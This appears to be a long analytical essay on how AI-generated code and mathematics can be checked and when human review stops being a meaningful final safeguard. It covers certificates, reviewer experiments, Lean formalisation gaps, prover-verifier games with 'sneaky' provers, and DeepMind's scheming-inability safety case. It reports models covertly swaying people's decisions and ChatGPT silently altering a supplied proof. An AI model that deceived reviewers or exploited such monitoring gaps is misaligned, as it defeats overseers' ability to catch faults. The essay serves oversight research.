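The audited model's lead matters much less when the reviewer can check its answer mechanically. Suppose a program claims that 1,022,117 is not a prime number and offers 1,009 × 1,013 as evidence. Anyone with a calculator can multiply the two numbers and see that the claim is true, without knowing how the program found the factors or whether it is usually right. Finding a factor by trying the prime numbers in order would take 169 divisions.

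Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trace their work on code review back to certificates. In proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee introduced in 1996, the supplier of a program also supplies a formal proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules, such as never writing to memory outside its own area. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. A false proof fails the check, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier.

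Certifying algorithms provide a certificate with every answer. For example, a program might have to divide people into two teams so that no rivals share a team. If a division exists, the program prints it and anyone can check it. If none exists, the program names three people who are all rivals of one another, or a longer ring with an odd number of people in which each is a rival of the next.

A certificate proves only one claim. The multiplication shows that 1,022,117 is not prime, but it doesn't show that 1,009 and 1,013 are. A proof that the pipeline change uses memory safely would not reveal the 400 missing test questions. To catch those, someone would have to write a rule that every entry in the old exclusion list must also be in the new one. The certificate could then be a table giving each old entry's position in the new list, which the audited model could not complete for the 400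 missing questions.

### Testimony, organised notes and grounded evidence

Most code comes without a certificate, so a reviewer has to rely on other evidence. Guo and colleagues sort it by who stands behind it:

- Testimony is the agent's own account, including its summary and any test results it reports.
- Structured evidence is material that the review software has selected and organised but not verified, such as a list of requirements and possible gaps.
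- Grounded evidence is the result of a check that the reviewing side ran itself.

The same test can therefore produce testimony when the agent runs it and grounded evidence when the reviewer runs it again.

One of their cases comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The agent was asked to make a database filter called `isnull` accept only True and False. It added a guard that rejects any value "not in (True, False)", along with a test. A reviewer could read the guard several times without seeing the fault. To decide whether a value is in a list, Python compares it with each entry, and in Python 1 equals True, so the guard lets the number 1 through. A test that tried the word "yes" would pass, because the guard rejects it, but the project's official test, which the agent had not seen, failed.

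A reviewer who has never heard of this quirk could still catch the mistake by running the filter with the value 1, but only if someone thinks of trying that value. Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement groundable if the reviewer has an independent check that can determine whether it holds.

### What unchecked notes do to a reviewer

The main experiment used 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve reported issues in ten open-source Python projects. Attempts counted as acceptable if they passed the projects' official tests, and 101 did not. In 76 of those, the agent had left out something the request needed. Six smaller or older models acted as reviewers and could accept, reject or answer "uncertain". Each voted five times, and the majority counted. Guo and colleagues designed the method on 32 of the attempts and kept the other 122 for the final test.

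Reviewer models given only the code change missed most omissions. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of them, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 accepted all nine of the changes with omissions in the design set. Giving reviewers the full record of the agent's work was not much better. With it, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 caught 17% of the omissions.

Structured evidence raised both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. On the design set, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the bad changes but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones, so a rejection multiplied the odds that a change was bad by only 1.06. The notes on one correct change to a PHP tool show why. They listed as warnings that the agent had edited a test file and that several of its test commands had failed, but the commands had failed because the agent's machine lacked the software to run them.

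Correct notes helped a great deal. Guo and colleagues made 15 faulty changes by deleting a piece of logic from correct ones, then named the missing piece in the notes. Llama's catch rate rose from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. So even a weak reviewer can use a correct hint, but in this test the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it.

### Giving weak reviewers the official test results

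Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers the results of the projects' official tests. For each reviewer, they used the design set to choose between a version that kept the unchecked warnings and one that removed them. The table shows the results on the remaining 122 changes, 90 of which were bad.

| Reviewer (billions of weights) | Catch rate, unchecked notes → official results | False rejection rate, unchecked notes → official results |
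|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32) | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% |
| Qwen 3 (235) | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (not public) | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both rates, and two judged every change correctly. Guo and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound because a change counted as acceptable if it passed the official tests, so a reviewer who read that it had passed already had the verdict. Reviewers also had instructions to reject a change if the relevant tests had failed. The experiment therefore shows that weak reviewers can usually act on decisive evidence, which is much easier than judging code, but developers have no such tests for new work.

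Some reviewers did poorly even with this. The 72-billion-weight Qwen still rejected nearly half of the acceptable changes, perhaps because its version kept the unchecked warnings. In a separate set, Llama rejected the correct PHP change in all five votes. One vote gave failed tests as the reason but cited a line stating that the tests had passed. Guo and colleagues conclude that when a check gives a clear result, a program should act on it directly instead of asking a small model to read it. A program would also have easily detected 137 submissions in which the agent changed nothing. Llama, shown only the empty change, accepted 64 of them.

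### Checks made without the answer

To find out how much of this benefit a developer could get without official tests, Guo and colleagues built a series of automatic checks:

1. If the agent changed nothing, the software rejects the submission.
2. If an analysis of the code finds an error that the change caused, such as a reference to a name that doesn't exist, the software rejects it.
3. A language model reads the request and the change and writes a test. The software keeps the test only if the old code fails it because the requested behaviour is missing. It then accepts the change if the new code passes and rejects it if the new code fails.
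4. If none of these steps gives a verdict, Llama reviews the change.

The condition in step 3 removes tests that the old code already passes, because passing one of those would not show that the change had repaired anything. For example, one request concerned the access permissions of uploaded files. The generated test checked that everyone could read an uploaded file. It failed on the old code, where only the owner could read the file, and passed on the new code. The change also passed the official tests.

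On 121 of the GPT-5.4 changes, the full procedure caught 76% of the bad changes and rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. On 59 changes by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 80% and 67%. At the first pair of rates, if 10% of all changes are bad, only about 11% of the rejected changes would be bad. The automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 cases. The other 85 went to Llama, the last step, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

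The generated tests were not very reliable either. When the new code passed one, the change was acceptable 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the whole set. When it failed, the change was unacceptable 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the whole set. These comparisons are rough because changes that received a usable test may have differed from the rest. Some tests covered only part of the request. Others were too strict and rejected even the human developers' solution, a problem Cuadron and Gupta also found in model-written tests.

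The condition in step 3 suits requests for missing behaviour, but it would be wrong for the pipeline change. The useful test there checks that the loader excludes every test question. The old code passes that test and the new code fails it, so the software would discard the test before running it on the new code. An audit for new harm needs tests that pass before the change and fail after it. A model could write those too, but the request would give it little idea of what to test, since nobody asked for the harm. Only nine of the 154 attempts broke something that had worked before, so the experiment is weak evidence about such cases. It also involved no human reviewers, and all the faults were honest mistakes.

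### What a Lean check settles

A test tries some inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover all of them. To formalise a mathematical result, someone writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If every step does, the formal statement is true, given the definitions and axioms it uses. No one has to follow the argument, so the proof can be far too long to read. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. An auditor could skip almost all of those lines but would still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

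The formal statement may not express what the auditor meant. Suppose the auditor wants a proof that the new loader removes every test question, but the audited model proves that it removes every record on the exclusion list. The proof could be correct and the loader could still let through any test questions missing from the list. Formal definitions can also differ from ordinary ones. For example, 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a familiar formula may have an unfamiliar meaning.

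The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, although the original expression is 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and this proof passed the check. The check therefore confirmed the statement but not the proof that the user had supplied.

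Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Another step has a different bound and argument in the Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

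This mismatch does no harm to someone who needs only the theorem. But it matters to a researcher who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because the Lean check did not cover that step as written.

### The 722 manuscripts

Much AI mathematics still has no formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and formed 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean proof.

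The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would not have accepted a false step caused by the wrong sign. But a model translating the proof into Lean could have corrected the sign without mentioning it, as ChatGPT corrected the factorisation, and the manuscript would have remained wrong.

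Readers have to rely on experts to check the results that have no formal proof, and the experts are far from finished. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. OpenAI said that some unformalised results could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the formalised share as about 42% in late November. It quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

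Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders see only the results OpenAI selected, so they can't tell how often the model offers a false proof.

Some manuscripts are hard even for specialists to assess. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and the reply described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That answer is no better than the unchecked notes in Guo and colleagues' experiment unless it comes with a specific error that someone can confirm.

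The company's own confidence can't replace a check either. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After experts had commented, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that one in which it had been confident was wrong. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. It kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. Others can't check the proof themselves until those pages are released, so they have to rely on testimony.

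Even when every result has a formal proof, some questions still need experts. OpenAI formalised an earlier group of results in Lean, published them in August as *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. Scientific American reported that the key step in one result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The result may still be correct, but Lean cannot determine whether it is new.

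An auditor with ten minutes could accept a formalised result after confirming that its statement and definitions mean what they should, though that check may require a specialist. If a proof is not formalised and the auditor cannot follow it, the only honest verdict is "uncertain".

### Training models to write checkable work

A developer can also train a model to make its work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became accurate but began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

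The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. Its reward was highest when it convinced the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong solution in the sneaky role. In each new round, the researchers trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so the prover had to find new ways to convince it.

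Ideally, the helpful prover would always be correct and the verifier would always accept its solutions, a property called completeness. The verifier would also reject every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind, a property called soundness. Real models can only approximate these properties. In an audit, imperfect completeness would mean false rejections, and imperfect soundness would mean missed faults.

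Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as solutions from before the training, and they were correct more often. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

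The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training in the game became unstable and the prover's solutions were poor and hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. But they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

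The method also needs problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether the solution is correct. Without known answers, a developer could reward the prover only for convincing the verifier. This would resemble the training for approval in Wen and colleagues' study, which made wrong answers more persuasive. Kirchner and colleagues tried such a reward as an attack on their verifiers. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training, and a successful attack meant that fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct.

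Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sreevatsa, Prasanna and Rushing in which rules for clearer writing improved monitoring by a trusted model. The October manuscripts suggest that legibility remains a problem, at least for difficult mathematics. Infobae reported that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had seen were better at citing other authors. It is unclear what legibility training, if any, the model had received.

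Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the tax by letting a model reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate, clear proof for the reader. This should suit mathematics, where a reader can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. It is riskier for code, because a clear explanation may describe something that the code doesn't do. Unless the code itself is legible, the auditor has to take the model's explanation on trust.

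### Judgements, delays and unnamed harms

Tests and formal proofs can't settle fuzzy research claims, because these claims have no agreed answer. Suppose the audited model reports that a new set of training examples makes an AI system more honest, because its score on a questionnaire rises from 62 to 70. The reviewing side can repeat the experiment and confirm both scores, but that won't settle whether the questionnaire measures honesty. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study had the same kind of doubt about one of the agents' measures. Legibility training like Kirchner and colleagues' would also be difficult here, because it needs correct answers to determine the reward.

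A decisive check on a plan may come too late. For example, a developer might plan to add users' conversations with a model to its training data every month. A program can confirm that the plan stays within budget and uses only permitted files, but it will take many months to see whether the model gradually picks up its own earlier mistakes from those conversations. The auditor could approve one month at a time and require a test before each renewal. That would help if the harm shows up early and the developer can undo it, but not if the first few months look harmless and the damage is permanent.

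Harms that nobody has named are even harder to check for. Each of these checks compares an action with something a person or model has specified, such as a safety rule, a test or a theorem. An action can pass every check and still do damage that none of them covers. This is the specification problem, and adding more checks helps only with harms that someone has foreseen.

A developer can rely less on foresight by requiring that nothing change except what the request mentions. Guo and colleagues point to a related method from 1998 called translation validation, which checks each output of an untrusted program generator instead of the generator itself. The pipeline change was only supposed to tidy the code and speed up training, so the reviewing side could run the old and new loaders on the same data and compare the records each lets through. Any of the 400 test questions in the data would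 then appear as differences, even if nobody had thought of test questions as a risk.

Someone still has to choose what to compare. The list of records would look the same even if the new loader also sent copies of them to an outside server. The comparison is also much less useful when a change is meant to alter the result. If the audited model replaces a hand-written rule for choosing data with learned scores, the two loaders might differ on a million records. Most of those differences could be intended by the developer, and the auditor would have ten minutes to find the harmful ones.

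## When does human review stop being a meaningful final check?

When no test or comparison settles whether an action is safe, the developer has to rely on the auditor's verdict. Whether an approval gives the developer a reason to believe the action is safe depends on how often the same auditor would have approved an unsafe one.

### What an approval is worth

An approval is informative only to the extent that the auditor is more likely to approve acceptable actions than bad ones. If both are equally likely to be approved, approved actions are as risky as flagged actions overall, however carefully the auditor reads them. After an approval, the odds that the action is bad equal the prior odds multiplied by (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false rejection rate).

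Suppose the filter flags 10,000 actions in a year and 1% of them, or 100, are bad. Three auditors might do as follows:

| | Good judge | Poor judge | Rarely objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Bad actions approved, of 100 | 10 | 40 | 95 |
| Acceptable actions approved, of 9,900 | 8,910 | 4,950 | 9,801 |
| Risk that an approved action is bad | 0.11% | 0.80% | 0.96% |

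The poor judge blocks half of the acceptable work and lowers the risk that an approved action is bad by only a fifth. A program that rejected half of all actions at random would block just as much acceptable work and let through 50 bad actions instead of 40, so the auditor's judgement stops ten more bad actions a year than chance would.

When the auditor who rarely objects does reject an action, the odds that it is bad rise fivefold, so the developer should take the rejection seriously. But this auditor approves nearly everything, and an approval hardly changes the risk. A final check depends on how much an approval lowers the risk, because approved actions are the ones that go ahead.

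A developer can tell a good judge from a useless one with about ten bad and ten acceptable test actions. If the judge is poor, rejecting 60% of bad actions and 50% of acceptable ones, the developer would need nearly 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those rates.

Catch rates and false rejection rates also differ between kinds of work. Suppose the auditor judges half the flagged actions well and guesses on the rest, rejecting half of those whether or not they are bad. The overall catch rate is 70% and the false rejection rate is 30%. An approval lowers the risk that an action is bad from 1% to 0.11% for the work the auditor understands, but leaves it at 1% for the rest. Average rates will therefore hide cases where review has stopped being meaningful for one kind of action but still works for others.

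### Taking the human away

An auditor can do well on this measure just by repeating a good trusted model's verdicts, so the developer also needs to ask whether outcomes would change if the trusted model decided without the human.

Suppose the trusted model judges the same 10,000 actions, and the auditor reads its verdicts before deciding:

| | Model alone | Auditor with the model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
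| Bad actions rejected, of 100 | 80 | 81 |
| Acceptable actions rejected, of 9,900 | 495 | 355 |
| Risk that an approved action is bad | 0.21% | 0.20% |

Here the auditor rejected four bad actions that the model had approved, but approved three bad actions that the model had rejected. Removing the auditor would make almost no difference to safety, but the developer would lose another 140 acceptable actions. The developer might reasonably keep the auditor to recover those actions, but shouldn't count the auditor as a second safeguard against bad ones.

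The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is not just a formality. Changing outcomes is not enough, since an auditor who overruled the model at random would change many of them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. A person can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it well enough that the two together do better than either alone. An auditor who adds nothing to the trusted model's verdicts might still be useful for taking over in an emergency.

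To run the removal test properly, the developer needs actions with known correct verdicts and a record of the model's verdict on each. A simpler version needs only ordinary records. If auditors depart from the model's verdict in three cases out of 1,000, removing the auditors could change at most three of those outcomes. A low number doesn't prove that the auditors are careless, because the model may have been right. But Shi and colleagues found that people correct fewer of a model's mistakes once they have seen its answers, so the developer can't assume that an auditor who agreed with the model checked the action.

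Comparing verdicts also misses some effects of having a reviewer. Engineers who expect a colleague to read a change may prepare it more carefully and give the AI model clearer instructions. To measure these effects, a developer could stop human review for a random selection of low-risk actions and later compare the number of faults in the reviewed and unreviewed groups.

### When one miss is too many

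Whether a risk of 0.11% is low enough depends on the damage a bad action would do. Suppose an approved change is worth $1,000 to the developer on average. If a bad one costs $20,000 to repair, the expected loss is about $22 per approval, far less than the change is worth. If a bad one does irreversible damage worth $1 billion, the expected loss is about $1.1 million per approval, and the developer would break even only if the risk fell to one in a million. To reduce the risk from 1% to that level while still wrongly rejecting 10% of acceptable actions, the auditor could miss only about one bad action in 11,000.

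Few flagged actions could do that much damage, so a starting estimate of 1% is far too high. If only one in 100,000 could, the good judge in the first example would reduce the risk to about one in 900,000, which is nearly low enough. But the developer does not know how rare such actions are. If the last 10,000 flagged actions included none, the true share could still be as high as three in 10,000, and the auditor would then have to catch all but about one in 330 of them.

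Expected losses also understate the difference between a repairable mistake and a permanent one. A developer that has had to retrain a contaminated model can still fix its review process, but after irreversible harm it may have no chance to apply what it learned.

A very low miss rate is hard to demonstrate because the auditor would almost never miss anything in a test of ordinary size. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n bad actions is (1 − m)^n. So for the developer to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below m, the auditor must catch about 3/m bad actions in a row. That is about 1,000 for a miss rate of one in 330, and about 33,000 for one in 11,000. At ten minutes each, 33,000 reviews would take about three working years.

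Making the test actions would be harder than reviewing them. Someone has to produce thousands of realistic bad actions and know that each is bad. If all 33,000 are variations on 50 kinds of flaw, a perfect score shows that the auditor can recognise those 50 kinds, but it is weak evidence that the auditor can recognise others. Auditors may also check more carefully during a test full of bad actions than in a normal week, when almost every action is fine.

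Sending more actions to the auditor might not help if reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, sending 64% of the 125 test actions for review let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. Turan assumed the shape of the decline and acknowledges that the result follows from it, so a developer would have to measure its own auditors to learn whether and when they tire.

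### A safety case that relied on human oversight

Developers already rely on human review when they argue that their models are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because this would require both situational awareness (knowing enough about its own circumstances to act on them) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Their tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

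DeepMind set the bar for stealth so high because it expected humans to oversee the model. It reasoned that companies' oversight of their employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. If ordinary review is weaker than that oversight, a less stealthy model could do severe harm, and showing that Gemini lacks exceptional stealth would be much weaker evidence that it is safe.

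Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged this step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. DeepMind's diagram of its argument cites "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in DeepMind's paper, only a short paragraph with an analogy. They concluded that DeepMind had asserted the human baseline without demonstrating it. The safety case also did not specify who reviews the model's work, what authority they have or how quickly they can step in.

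Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, people made a change through a privileged channel, and it got past the normal controls without needing exceptional stealth.

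The CrowdStrike outage is a strong objection to the claim as DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital loss is a weaker one, because it was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. Neither case shows how often reviewers miss deliberate sabotage, because both faults were accidental, whereas a saboteur has to get a harmful change past people who may be looking for one.

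The reviewers' other objections concern the comparison between AI models and employees. Even if oversight of employees works well, DeepMind would have to show that it oversees AI models at least as closely and that the models are similar enough to people. Models work faster, can produce more than people can read, and may know more about the code than the reviewer. Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. DeepMind had listed several of these problems but had not resolved them. Barrett and colleagues report that in DeepMind's own tests, current models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

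Barrett and colleagues also describe how oversight could fade without any scheming. A team first gives a model low-risk jobs and checks its work closely. As the model builds a good record, the team gives it more important jobs and checks less. Eventually nobody understands the system well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. They judge this highly plausible where a company has no strong controls to prevent it, but they did not measure it in any company.

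The reviewers who criticized DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research, and they held it to the stricter standard of a deployment decision. They deliberately looked for faults, an approach they recommend to counter the bias of a safety case's authors. They also praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

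Their most practical suggestion is that DeepMind provide evidence of how well reviewers and monitoring systems perform in realistic conditions, and whether the layers of oversight fail independently. That evidence would include catch rates and false rejection rates, but these would still be too imprecise for the most dangerous uses. Barrett and colleagues note that safety engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this just by testing a system from the outside. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion trials without a failure. A developer with several safeguards would not need human review alone to be that reliable, but would need evidence that the other safeguards don't miss the same actions the auditor misses.

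### The oversight gap

A company can also lose control gradually across thousands of decisions that each seem too small for a safety case. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both amounts from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools available. A company can have plenty of capacity and still review little because review is slow and expensive.

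Oversight here means that people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking AI-generated work for errors. An auditor who approves 200 changes a day without understanding them does not reduce the gap in oversight, even though the company records 200 human decisions.

Automation could widen the gap if a company employs fewer researchers, if results become harder to understand, or if faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. It could also narrow the gap if researchers use the time they save to check work, or if more capable models make fewer errors. AI models also leave far more detailed logs than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves.

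Chan and colleagues propose ways to track the gap but do not report measurements of it. They also do not specify how much oversight would be enough, because people disagree about how to weigh safety against cost and speed. Their measures could therefore show that the gap is growing, but would not be enough by themselves to determine when review becomes meaningless.

One of Chan and colleagues' measures comes close to a removal test. A company would track what share of its AI-generated code and analysis turns out to have defects, and compare work that received different levels of oversight. Companies usually review the riskiest work most closely, so if closely reviewed work had as many defects as unreviewed work, the reviews could be useless, or they could equally have reduced defects in risky work to the ordinary level. Assigning the level of review at random would separate these explanations,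 at least for work that is safe enough to leave unreviewed. The measure would also miss defects that nobody finds. Chan and colleagues expect it to be the most laborious of their oversight measures for companies to adopt.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It would not necessarily cover a coding agent inside an AI company. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the system's output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

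These requirements do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. These dates reflect the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

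Article 14 mostly describes what the overseer must be able to do, and sets no required rate of catching errors or other measure of whether the overseer succeeds. An auditor might have a stop button, full authority and a good grasp of the system's general limits, yet be unable to tell whether a particular output is wrong. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since warnings did not prevent over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

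For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the article also forbids anyone to act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. If each person catches 90% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent, the pair will confirm only 1% of false matches but will also reject 19% of true ones. If the second person usually trusts the first instead of checking separately, most of that protection disappears.

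### Actions that remain unjudged

Suppose the auditors return "uncertain" for 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged actions, and 1% of those are bad. The developer still has to decide how to handle all 2,000.

Rejecting all 2,000 actions by default would stop 20 bad ones and 1,980 acceptable ones. If an acceptable action is worth $1,000, this is worthwhile only when a bad one does more than $99,000 of damage on average. The two-person rule for biometric matches is a default rejection, since a match that nobody can confirm leads to no action. Barrett and colleagues apply a similar rule to whole systems, arguing that a developer can't accept the remaining risks while its safety case has unresolved objections. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise accept that their form of debate will reject some true claims. Default rejection protects less if the audited model can keep resubmitting the work. An auditor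 who misses a bad action 10% of the time has about a 41% chance of approving it at least once in five independent attempts.

A specialist could judge some of the 2,000 changes, and Gaube and colleagues recommend spreading oversight across several people, with a domain expert reviewing borderline cases. If each change took a day, reviewing all of them would take nine specialists a year, and the people who need the changes would have to wait. When no human can follow the reasoning, the developer will still have no verdict after that delay.

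The developer could avoid many of these cases by narrowing what the audited model may do. It might let the model speed up the data loader but not touch the exclusion list, or require changes short enough to read. Barrett and colleagues list granting permissions beyond what the task needs among the human errors that make severe harm possible. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep lists of what AI models may do with and without human approval, which would at least show managers where nobody is checking. But narrower permissions also mean giving up some of the work the developer wanted a more capable model to do. Limits on one copy of a model may also be misleading, because many copies with narrow permissions can together have broad access.

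Running the action where the developer can undo it limits the harm from a mistake but doesn't make mistakes less likely. For the pipeline change, engineers could keep the old loader, train a trial model with the new one and release nothing until they had compared the two. Article 14 similarly requires that people be able to reverse a system's output and stop the system safely. Buhl's sketch of a safety case based on debate also assumes a setting that tolerates some errors. But a trial training run can be expensive, and engineers will reverse the change only if they notice the fault, which here would show up only as better scores. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending private data to an outside server. Barrett and colleagues warn that a supposedly isolated test environment may contain real passwords or connections to working systems.

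Finally, the developer can accept the residual risk and let the actions go ahead. This requires nothing extra at first, but on average 20 of the 2,000 actions will be bad. Article 14 does not rule this out, since it requires oversight that aims to "prevent or minimise" risks, not eliminate them. Barrett and colleagues would allow it only after someone has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. They criticise DeepMind for apparently accepting the weaknesses it had listed without estimating their size or explaining why they were tolerable.

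Accepting a risk is easier to defend when the people who accept it would also bear the damage. A company can choose to risk wasting its own training run, but it has less right to accept risks on behalf of the millions of people who use its products. DeepMind has said, in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, that society should judge whether a harm is severe. Society has no part in a ten-minute audit, so following this principle would require setting limits in advance.

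The developer could combine these choices, for example by rejecting any unjudged action that could do permanent damage, testing the reversible ones in isolation and sending the most valuable to specialists. It would still need to know which actions are reversible, and an auditor who does not understand an action may not be able to tell whether it can be reversed.

### Keeping a human decision anyway

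Some people would keep a human making the decision even where this catches few errors. Gaube and colleagues note that many fields increasingly see human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Overseers also make judgements about justice and fairness, which a test can't measure because they have no agreed answer. An accountable person should arguably make such decisions even if a model would decide similarly, because those affected can ask that person for reasons and challenge them.

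Regular review may also preserve people's ability to intervene. If people stop reading the pipeline's code because the trusted model judges it better, in a few years nobody may be able to take over when the trusted model fails. Barrett and colleagues similarly say that keeping control requires people who understand the state of the system. This is a good argument for reviews in which the auditor learns something, but not for approving work that the auditor cannot follow.

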